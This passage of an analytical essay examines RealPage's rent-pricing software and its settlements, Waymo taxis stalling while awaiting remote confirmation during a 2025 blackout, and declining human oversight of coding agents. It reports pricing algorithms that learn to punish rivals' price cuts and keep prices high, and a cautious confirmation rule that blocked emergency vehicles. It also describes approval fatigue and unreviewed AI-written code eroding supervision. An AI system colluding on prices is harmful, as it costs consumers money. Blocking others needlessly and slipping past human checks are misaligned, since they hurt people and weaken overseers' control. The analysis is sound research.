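### What the acceptance rates measure

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan was within 1% of it. The Justice Department reports that, by this definition, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. By RealPage's 1% measure, property managers accepted advice less often than Westin's air traffic controllers accepted their colleagues' solutions, so they do not look especially compliant.

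The wider bands that the department treats as evidence of influence are weak evidence. If the software recommends raising a rent from $1,500 to $1,530 and the manager ignores it, the rent is still within 2% of the recommendation. Most daily changes are probably small, so many rents would fall within 5% even if managers never looked at the recommendations. Some of the 40% to 50% may not be real acceptances either. To measure the software's influence, we would need to know what rents the managers would have set without it, and we cannot learn that from these figures.

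Acceptance rates can also understate the software's influence. Suppose it recommends raising a $1,500 rent by $5 every week, and the manager rejects half of the increases. After a year the rent is still $130 higher, because each rejection only postpones an increase and leaves the earlier ones in place.

Overrides also applied only to the rent for the floor plan. Whether or not the manager had accepted the recommendation, the software then calculated a price for each flat and each length of lease. If many leases at competing buildings were due to end in twelve months, it could raise the price of a twelve-month lease so that fewer flats would become vacant at the same time. The department therefore alleges that a landlord who overrode every recommendation would still charge rents influenced by rivals' private data. Landlords could choose in the software's settings whether to use competitors'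 vacancies in this way, and one of the largest did so in 98% of its buildings.

The landlords also talked to one another. In May 2021, at an online meeting for RealPage customers, representatives of fifteen landlords used the chat to share plans to raise rents and cut discounts. One asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" If the allegations are true, rents might have moved together partly because of these conversations, which makes it hard to tell how much the software contributed.

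### What happened to rents and petrol prices

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied US rents in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), using data from 2005 to 2019 on which property managers had adopted pricing software. Rents in buildings with the software rose more in booms and fell more in downturns than rents in other buildings in the same market. That suggests the software helped landlords respond to demand, which can benefit renters when demand is weak.

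Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether the landlords were competing. They estimated how renters choose between buildings, then calculated which rents would be best for each landlord alone and which would be best for all the software's users together. Actual rents fitted the second set better. They estimated that coordination raised rents by an average of about $25 a month per flat. This estimate depends on their model of renters' choices, because landlords would also charge more without coordinating if their tenants were less willing to move than the model assumes.

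Their finding about downturns fits poorly with the government's claim that the software worked against rent cuts. The data end before RealPage launched AIRM in 2020, so the software may have changed since. Or users may have cut rents sooner than other landlords, but by less than they would have without the guardrails.

RealPage says its use of private data led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, because the rents in that data are typically lower than advertised ones (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, 2025). The claim is plausible for a landlord who would otherwise copy advertised rents, but it doesn't address the government's main concern, which is what happens when competing landlords share the same information and adviser.

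German petrol stations provide cleaner evidence because many local markets have only one or two sellers. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first circulated in 2020. They could not observe which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, so they used adoption across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

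In the 2020 version, margins rose by about 9% at stations with local competitors and did not rise at stations without any. Where there were two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. Software that merely forecast demand better should have helped a station with no competitors too, so this pattern suggests competition weakened. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. The main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, and some stations may have changed how they set prices for another reason.

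Petrol prices in Germany are public, because stations must report each change to a government database. The programs could therefore have learned to avoid competing even if they exchanged no private data.

### Programs that learn to punish a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed how this could happen in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two sellers, each using its own learning program to set prices. Each program was designed only to maximise its own profit and could not communicate with the other. It stored the last pair of prices, kept a running estimate of the long-term profit from each possible response, and sometimes tried a price at random.

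If a product costs 1 to make, competing sellers in this market would charge about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.92. Two programs settled on prices that gave them roughly 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn over competition. That share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one of the two programs to cut its price, the other cut its own price in the next round, and both then returned to the old level over several rounds. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable, although nobody had programmed either seller to punish.

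The programs took an average of about 850,000 rounds to settle. RealPage's software recommends rents once a day, and at that pace learning would take more than 2,300 years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) that the way this type of program works gives no immediate reason for alarm. A company could train its program in simulation before using it, but Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) that trained programs consistently failed to keep prices high when they met rivals they had not trained with. They also found that limiting the strategies a program could learn made the high prices more durable.

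More recent theory suggests that long training and punishment are not always necessary for high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues analysed a seller whose program learns to earn about as much over time as it would have by charging the best single price. A second seller then picks whatever pricing policy earns it the most against that program. Prices end up close to a monopolist's, even if the second seller ignores everything the first one does and so cannot punish it. This is a mathematical result about two sellers who move in sequence, and it doesn't show how often real markets work this way.

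None of these programs closely resembles RealPage's. According to the government, RealPage trained its models on past leases to predict supply and demand, and generally retrained them three or four times a year. Landlords could also coordinate more directly, because their competitors used the same models. The simulations matter more for remedies, because they describe a way to reach high prices that a ban on sharing private data would not prevent.

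### What the federal settlement changes

A federal judge approved the government's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The settlement's terms, set out in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), cover data, software settings and the treatment of people who reject a recommendation.

| | Before, as the government alleges | Under the proposed judgment |
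|---|---|---|
| Data behind a recommendation | Competitors' signed rents, vacancies and applications | The owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Private data used to train models | Regularly updated records from many landlords | Records at least 12 months old and not from current leases |
| Auto-approve limits | Defaults of 3% a day and 8% a week | Each customer must set its own |
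| Room to move outside the local range | Above the top but not below the bottom | The customer can allow as much room below as above |
| Weak demand | Software could lower the target number of leases | Software may not lower the target, except for rounding |
| Rejecting a recommendation | Written reason and review by an adviser | RealPage may not impede or discourage it |

The last row protects a manager's freedom to decide on each recommendation. Landlords may still record why they rejected a recommendation, but RealPage may not reward them for accepting one or reward its own staff for getting them to accept. This should make overrides easier, but managers were already rejecting about half of the recommendations and, according to the government, the market-wide strategy continued anyway. The limits on data and guardrails affect every recommendation, including those that nobody reads.

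Under these limits, competing landlords can still get recommendations from the same software. In the earlier example, the software could still follow a $40 increase in local rents by using advertised rents, if those rose too. It might even recommend higher rents than before, because advertised rents can leave out discounts. A flat advertised at $1,600 a month costs the tenant an average of $1,467 a month over a year if the first month is free, but if the landlord offers the free month privately, public data will show only the $1,600. But the limits also create new room for rent cuts, so their overall effect on rents is uncertain.

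The settlement makes it easier for outsiders to explain what the software does. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), officials may inspect the code and require documents that describe how it sets prices. A monitor will check whether RealPage's use of data and software features complies with the rules, but will not be responsible for measuring rents. The monitor's term is three years, which the department may extend by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years unless the department ends it after four. During the first five years, the department can seek further measures if it decides the judgment has failed to remedy the alleged violations.

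The private lawsuits address the joint outcome, but only after renters have paid. A court in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million on 15 October 2026, and Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that 41 property companies are paying and deny wrongdoing. Split among 3 million homes, the total would be about $120 each, or less than five months of the $25 increase that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated. The claims also cover seven years and a third RealPage product, and lawyers' fees come out of the total. Realtid says the case against RealPage continues. The headline of Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, suggests that the case is over, but the dismissal she quotes applies only to the settling defendants.

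### State laws on shared pricing software

New York went further than the federal settlement by forbidding landlords to follow certain software recommendations at all. Its law, which Multifamily Dive describes as the first such state ban, took effect in December 2025. One provision made it illegal for landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage sued, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing that provision.

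The judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects to a limited degree, and called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026). Her main objection was that the provision did not distinguish public from private data. As she read it, a landlord could break the law by taking the advice of a consultant who had used software to analyse advertised rents.

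Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that a separate ban still prohibits helping landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing software for that purpose. The attorney general asked the court on 14 October to reconsider, and RealPage had opposed the request by 28 October.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers shared pricing algorithms in all industries. It bans using them as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it bans coercing anyone to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends. The second rule, like the federal settlement, protects each individual pricing decision. It would do little about a strategy that forms because landlords willingly accept the recommendations.

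New Jersey's law, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, is closer to the federal limits on data. It forbids landlords to pay for software that coordinates rents using competitors' private information. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks this may make the law harder to challenge than New York's provision. The law would also allow the kind of learning that may have raised petrol margins in Germany, where every petrol price was public.

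Lawmakers could cover that case by banning software that responds to competitors' prices, but ordinary competition depends on sellers responding to one another. A landlord who cuts his rent because the landlord opposite has done so is competing in the way the law is meant to encourage. Regulators would have to distinguish that response from one that keeps rents high, which would take data on rents as well as on software. Economists could start by using the federal settlement to compare rents before and after RealPage changed its software, in neighbourhoods where many landlords used it and in similar ones where few did.

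## Driverless taxis that ask people for confirmation

Property managers could leave a RealPage recommendation unread until 9:30 in the morning without harm, but a driverless taxi that stops at a junction to ask a person whether it may cross holds up traffic until it gets an answer. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power after a substation fire, and many traffic signals went dark. Taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, sent requests for confirmation at these signals faster than Waymo's staff could reply, and some of the cars blocked traffic while they waited.

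### What the cars ask and who decides

Waymo's driverless taxis can send questions to remote assistance staff, who answer them but do not drive the vehicle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the role to that of a dispatcher who advises a lorry driver. His company, Aurora, runs driverless lorries and was one of seven companies that answered questions from Senator Edward Markey in early 2026.

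According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the car's software sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, sometimes even if it could confidently carry on. The request goes to an available agent with the right training, who may have to check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent answers, on average within "a matter of seconds", and then waits for a request from another car. Agents do not watch the cars between requests, and they cannot steer or brake. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. It also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at two miles an hour, but Waymo says it had never used the tool outside training.

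Waymo insists in *Advice, not control* (2026) that the car keeps the driving decision. The software can reject an agent's suggestion, and it has usually resolved its question before the agent replies. The car had less freedom at a dark traffic signal. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services, Waymo (2026) explained that cars that asked for confirmation there waited until an agent had dealt with the request. A car could reject the agent's confirmation but would not proceed without a reply, so if every agent was busy, it stayed where it was without anyone having decided that it should.

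Bainbridge's condition for stopping a machine was that the stopped state be safe. Waiting for confirmation is a cautious choice for a single taxi on a quiet street, but a taxi that waits at a junction may be safe for its passenger while it blocks everyone behind it.

### From the first dark signals to the end of service

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, and they mostly did. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, though the company does not say how many of those crossings followed a long wait. The cars asked for confirmation because of a rule that Waymo had adopted as a precaution during its early deployment and that had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, acknowledged in the California Public Utilities Commission's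 *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) that the company had designed the rule with a bias towards asking.

According to Waymo's filing, the company detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and for several hours its cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back, but only because its own depots were losing power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and replies slowed. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back in waves.

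Waymo attributes the late surge to the growing number of junctions without working traffic lights that its cars met as the outage went on. The sun also sets at about five o'clock in San Francisco in late December, and darkness may have lowered the cars' confidence, but Waymo does not mention this. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers told city supervisors that they had not stopped sooner because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

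California requires companies to count stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 such stops. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is giving the number of stops when it describes over 1,500 stalled taxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, at least 63 by the authority's count.

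The stops add up to at least 53 hours. The true total may be far higher, but Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. As Waymo points out, the 53 hours include stops caused by congestion and by other drivers, and stops away from dark signals, so the confirmation rule did not cause all of the delay. However, the company has not published a breakdown that would show how many stops remain when those are excluded.

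Few cars obstructed emergency services, but the effect was serious. Waymo vehicles, at least three in all, delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In January, Stoddard had told the commission that Waymo knew of a small number of stops in front of emergency vehicles, all "of short duration".

Firefighters could in principle have had the cars moved by calling Waymo's hotline. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had delayed answers on the hotline too. The city's way of overriding the cars therefore failed when the cars did. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, reached Waymo's executives almost immediately and asked them to take the cars off the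 streets, but fire crews cannot rely on the mayor to intervene for them.

### An illustrative queue

Waymo has not disclosed how many requests its cars sent that evening or how many agents were there to answer them, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose that a fleet has 800 cars, that each normally asks one question every two hours, and that an agent needs 30 seconds to answer. The fleet then sends 400 requests an hour, which keeps about 3.3 agents busy. At that rate, 20 agents would be more than enough. If the signals fail and each car asks ten times an hour, the fleet sends 8,000 requests an hour, which would take about 67 agents to answer.

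| | Ordinary hour | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from 800 cars | 400 | 8,000 |
| Staff needed to keep up | 3.3 | 67 |
| Requests that 20 staff can answer | All 400 | 2,400 |
| Growth of the backlog, at first | None | 5,600 an hour |

The backlog cannot keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If each car asks after every six minutes of driving, 20 agents release 40 cars a minute, so about 240 cars are moving and the other 560 are standing still. Each car waits 14 minutes for every six it drives. Starting from normal traffic, the queue would reach about 500 cars in a quarter of an hour. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests surged, which would have been much too slow on these figures.

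Ten questions an hour is a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Waymo's 7,000 crossings average eight to nine over the day for each car that entered the area, so the real cars probably asked less often. But 20 agents would begin to fall behind once each car asked more than three times an hour.

### Why average demand was a poor guide

On an ordinary day, cars request confirmation for unrelated reasons. One meets a double-parked van, while another across the city has a bag on its back seat. Because the requests are independent, more requests from some cars tend to be offset by fewer from others, and the total hardly varies. In the illustration, ten agents would be enough to answer every request immediately more than 99.9% of the time. A manager with years of such records could reasonably conclude that having 20 agents was wasteful.

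A blackout gives hundreds of cars a reason to ask for confirmation within the same hour. Yet one six-hour blackout a year would raise the average number of staff needed over the year only from 3.33 to 3.38. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage, to ensure it has enough staff. That should prepare it for predictable peaks such as Friday nights, but not for a blackout caused by a substation fire.

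The stops may also have caused more stops. A taxi waiting at a junction lengthens the queue behind it, and other taxis then meet blocked lanes and impatient drivers, which give them more reasons to ask for help. At some junctions, the taxis also had to deal with police officers directing traffic by hand. No single party chose the jam. The confirmation rule had been reasonable for a small fleet, and it stayed in place as the fleet grew.

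According to its published figures, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles in six American cities, or about one for every 43 vehicles. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 requests an hour. That would be just enough for the blackout in the illustration, provided every agent had the right training and the other five cities needed no help. The figures date from two months after the outage, and Waymo withheld its detailed staffing ratios.

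About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on them in a local emergency. Their location may affect how well they know local roads, but it can't explain the backlog. A message typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an agent abroad, compared with 150 milliseconds for an agent in the United States, while the stops that California counts last at least 120 seconds.

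### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At the supervisors' hearing on 2 March 2026, its incident manager, Sam Cooper, said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but he could not say how many people it had added. "Absolutely we did not perform well," he said of the company's communication that day, as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

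Regulators struggled at first to find out how many cars had stopped. In January Robert Mason, the judge in the utilities commission's proceeding, asked how that number alone could be a trade secret. Stoddard answered that competitors could combine it with a map of dark traffic signals to work out how heavily Waymo used its fleet. Three weeks later Waymo disclosed the number voluntarily, but told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules then under discussion.

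California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the vehicles, adopted new rules on 28 April, and the provisions on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and that local officials can close areas to driverless vehicles during an emergency. The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet, or where and in what weather it drives, according to the trucking news site CDLLife. Police can issue notices for traffic violations, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

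The 30-second rule should help a dispatcher who would otherwise spend 53 minutes on hold. But it applies to people who call the company, so a car's request for confirmation could still wait much longer. Closing an area may keep new cars out, but it does not move a car that is already waiting for permission to cross a dark junction. The power to limit fleet size comes closest to addressing the cause, because it lets the department set the number of cars on the road according to how many requests a company can answer. To do that, the department would need to know both numbers.

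A second jam happened three days after the emergency provisions took effect. More than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks, and driverless vehicles stalled in traffic lanes despite a planned exclusion zone. Some reportedly ran out of battery, and tow trucks needed three to four hours to remove some of them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. This may have been a different failure, since nobody quoted in the article blames a shortage of remote staff, but a single event again affected many cars at once. Lurie asked the state to make companies share live data with cities and prove through testing that their vehicles can handle large public events.

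### More staff or fewer questions

Waymo could keep every confirmation if it had enough agents. In the illustration, it would need 67 on duty at all hours, and more than 60 of them would usually have nothing to do. Sharing agents among several cities reduces the cost, since a blackout seldom hits more than one city. An earthquake could generate far more questions than a blackout, and Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the commission that he doubted any company could have enough remote operators to handle an earthquake. People on call at home would cost less, but they might arrive after the queue had formed, and they would have had less practice than the regular staff. Tesla's lawyer said that its cars had carried on without interruption that day. Each of those cars had a driver, which avoids the capacity problem but gives up the savings that driverless taxis are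 meant to provide.

More agents would not make each answer more reliable. Waymo judges its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests, and a long queue gives them another reason to hurry. The air traffic controllers Westin studied accepted more of a machine's advice when traffic was busy. Agents can also be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software can refuse unsafe advice, but that did not prevent the error. A car that asks because it is unsure will have trouble recognising a wrong answer.

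Waymo has mainly chosen to have its cars ask for confirmation less often. When it marks a region as blacked out, one decision replaces many confirmations, and the person making it can consider the whole outage instead of spending a few seconds on each junction. People then tune the cars' behavior instead of approving each crossing, which probably uses their attention better, but it also removes a check on each junction. An agent looking through a car's cameras might notice an officer waving traffic through or a cyclist the software had misjudged. Because the cars run the same software, a mistake about one kind of dark junction could recur across the city with nobody looking. If the software were dangerously wrong in one crossing out of a thousand, 7,000 crossings would include about seven such mistakes.

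A company can also reduce the number of cars that might need confirmation. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available if necessary. In the illustration, 20 agents could keep up with 240 cars during the blackout, so the company would have to withdraw 560 of the 800. Passengers would lose rides when buses and trains might also have stopped. The company would need to start withdrawing cars early, because they would also have to cross junctions without working traffic lights on the way to a depot. Aurora's lorries perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody responds. A taxi can do something similar only if it finds a place to stop before it reaches the junction.

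If the confirmations were catching few mistakes, asking for fewer of them and withdrawing cars early looks like a better plan than hiring enough people to handle the worst hour. The effect on safety depends on how often a person's answer changes what the car was going to do. Waymo should be able to work this out, because it logs every exchange between an agent and a car. Markey asked for the proportion of requests in which a person's input altered the car's driving plan, but Waymo withheld it as a trade secret. The limit on how much people can confirm also applies to other work that machines submit for approval, including computer code.

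## Programmers who supervise coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses an AI language model to search a company's code, edit files and run commands, choosing each step based on earlier results. For example, if a programmer asks it to make a website reject expired passwords, the agent might find the file that handles logins, change it, run the tests, find that two fail and edit the file again. It continues until the tests pass or it needs help. The agent can ask the programmer to confirm every step, but one task may take hundreds of steps.

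### Where a person can step in

The programmer sets the task and can add limits, such as leaving the payment code alone. While the agent works, she can approve or refuse each step, or interrupt to correct the agent. When it finishes, its edits usually become a pull request, a proposal to merge them into the shared code. A colleague can then review the change and approve or reject it. If a merged change turns out to be bad, somebody can revert (undo) it.

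Review protects the shared code, but it comes too late to stop a command that deletes a customer database. The programmer has to refuse that step or interrupt it in time. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million actions by agents that run on the company's Claude models. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though Claude itself classified the actions.

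Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default needs the user's approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the approval prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that prevents dangerous actions, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needed to do. They could also turn the prompts off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. The company then added an "auto mode", which it describes as a safer way to skip permissions.

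The programmer, the agent and the company that keeps revising the agent therefore form a joint system. Anthropic changed the tool because of users' habit of clicking "approve", and users will form new habits with the changed tool. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to request approval before an action.

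These questions help a user who is not watching closely, but only if the agent recognises when it is unsure. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent that has confidently misunderstood the task will not ask, and a user who relies on its questions may assume that the work is going well.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic measured supervision by the share of sessions in which users turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent run without manual approval, and by the share of turns that users interrupted. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

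The comparison by experience covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Some of this change may reflect which users stay rather than what they learn. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so even someone who signed up on the first possible day would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it from the start, while more cautious users may have given up or used it less. The default setting also matters, since everyone starts with manual approval and some people may take a while to find the alternative.

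### Weaker supervision or a different kind

One interpretation is that supervision weakens with experience, because users give up many small checks and interrupt only slightly more often. Suppose a session has 20 turns, each with ten steps that need approval. A new user who approves everything by hand has 200 chances to refuse a step and interrupts once. An experienced user on auto-approve has no such chances and interrupts about twice. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the figures this way, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Automation complacency would produce this pattern if the agent proved reliable in a user's first few hundred sessions.

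Anthropic prefers another interpretation, that experienced users stop approving steps and start watching for trouble. It argues that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. This view has some merit. Most of the 200 approvals may be reflex clicks, in which case the new user's supervision was weaker than it looked. Two interruptions by someone who can recognize a bad approach could easily be more useful.

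The published rates are compatible with both interpretations because they are measured per turn, and a turn can contain any amount of work. If experienced users set tasks that take twice as many steps, their 9% rate per turn is equivalent to about 4.5% for a turn as long as a newcomer's, slightly below the newcomers' 5%.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If these shares are the same for experienced users, those users interrupt to correct the agent or give it missing information in about three turns out of a hundred.

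Anthropic's figures for its own staff have the same ambiguity. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People could have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, because they trusted it more and noticed fewer of them, or both. At outside companies that build agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but human involvement is therefore lowest where mistakes may be hardest to spot.

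To separate the two interpretations, researchers would need to know how many mistakes there were to catch. With users' consent, they could plant harmless errors in some sessions, such as an edit to the wrong file or a deleted test. If supervision has merely changed form, experienced people on auto-approve should catch at least as many of these errors as newcomers who approve each step, and before the errors could do damage. If it has weakened, they will catch fewer, or notice them only at the end. The researchers should also follow the same people from their first session onwards, to tell whether experienced users differ because they have learned or because others have dropped out. A later Anthropic study used about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to show how any one person's habits change.

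### When finished changes outnumber reviewers

A user who lets an agent run can still rely on a reviewer to find its mistakes, but how well this works depends on how many finished changes need review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company paid for the AI tools and did not limit their use.

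*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This comparison uses the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

AI may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated a 1.46-fold gain. Developers chose when to start using AI, so other factors may have contributed to that gain. The study found little sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to game the target, as the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Whatever the cause of the increase, reviewers had twice as many changes to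 read.

The whole company produced 3.1 times as many changes, because it also had more developers, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues also separated reviews that contained a written comment from silent approvals. Multiplying their percentages gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes the company used to produce.

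| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved the change without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed the change | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers wrote comments on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold, and silent approvals almost tripled. A reviewer can approve a change silently with one click but has to write out an objection. RealPage's software gave property managers a similar reason to agree.

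If developers had spent as many hours on review as before, the time available for each change would have fallen to 1/2.09, or about 48%, of what it was. Dividing the growth in reviewers (1.5 times) by the growth in changes (3.1 times) also gives about 48%. Because people skipped some reviews, each change they did review would have received about 63% as much time as before, although the typical change was longer.

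He and colleagues' data do not show whether this happened, because they recorded how long each review took, not how many hours people spent reading. Changes labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other changes of similar size that the same author wrote in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments. But a change can wait three days for somebody who then reads it for five minutes, so people may still have spent less time reading the AI-authored changes.

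Reviewers' actions are better evidence. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while the number he or she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals must have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. But I would be surprised if reviewers had read the extra changes as carefully and found nothing more to comment on. I suspect reading time per change fell, though nobody has measured by how much.

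Delays across the company fell because more changes bypassed its review queue, not because reviewing got faster. Some of those changes went through a new system of AI review and automatic approval. Among changes that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge before the increase, more than 114 hours at the worst point and still more than 73 hours in 2026. Waymo also relieved its queue partly by having its cars send fewer confirmation requests.

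### What the flat error rates can tell us

The company has seen no obvious sign of damage so far. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of changes left unmerged rose by two-thirds. The share of changes that were reverts declined slightly. Programmers who submitted AI-written changes were more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but they were also more likely, by about the same amount, to open a new feature. They therefore seem to have been busier in general rather than spending more of their time on repairs.

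This is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It may also mean that much of the earlier human review caught little that the tests and the AI reviewers would have missed. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it, and a design that makes the code harder to change may cause no trouble for a year. He and colleagues say their measures don't cover incidents or maintainability. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, which might have revealed some of the damage that takes longer to appear.

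Code in public repositories shows a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses review at 224 organisations that publish AI research code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The rate was lowest, under 30%, for contributors the study calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents. Even in early 2024, before these tools were in use, others reviewed only about half of that group's changes.

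At He and colleagues' company, too, AI-authored changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, so reviewers there don't seem to have singled out AI code for less attention. Human review became less common for all changes because there were more of them, and the target counted merged changes whether or not anyone had read them. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for review and decide in advance which changes may skip it, which would at least make leaving code unreviewed a deliberate choice.

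Review also spreads knowledge of how the code works. A company could therefore keep its revert rate flat while the number of people who can explain its software shrinks.

### What programmers learn when AI helps

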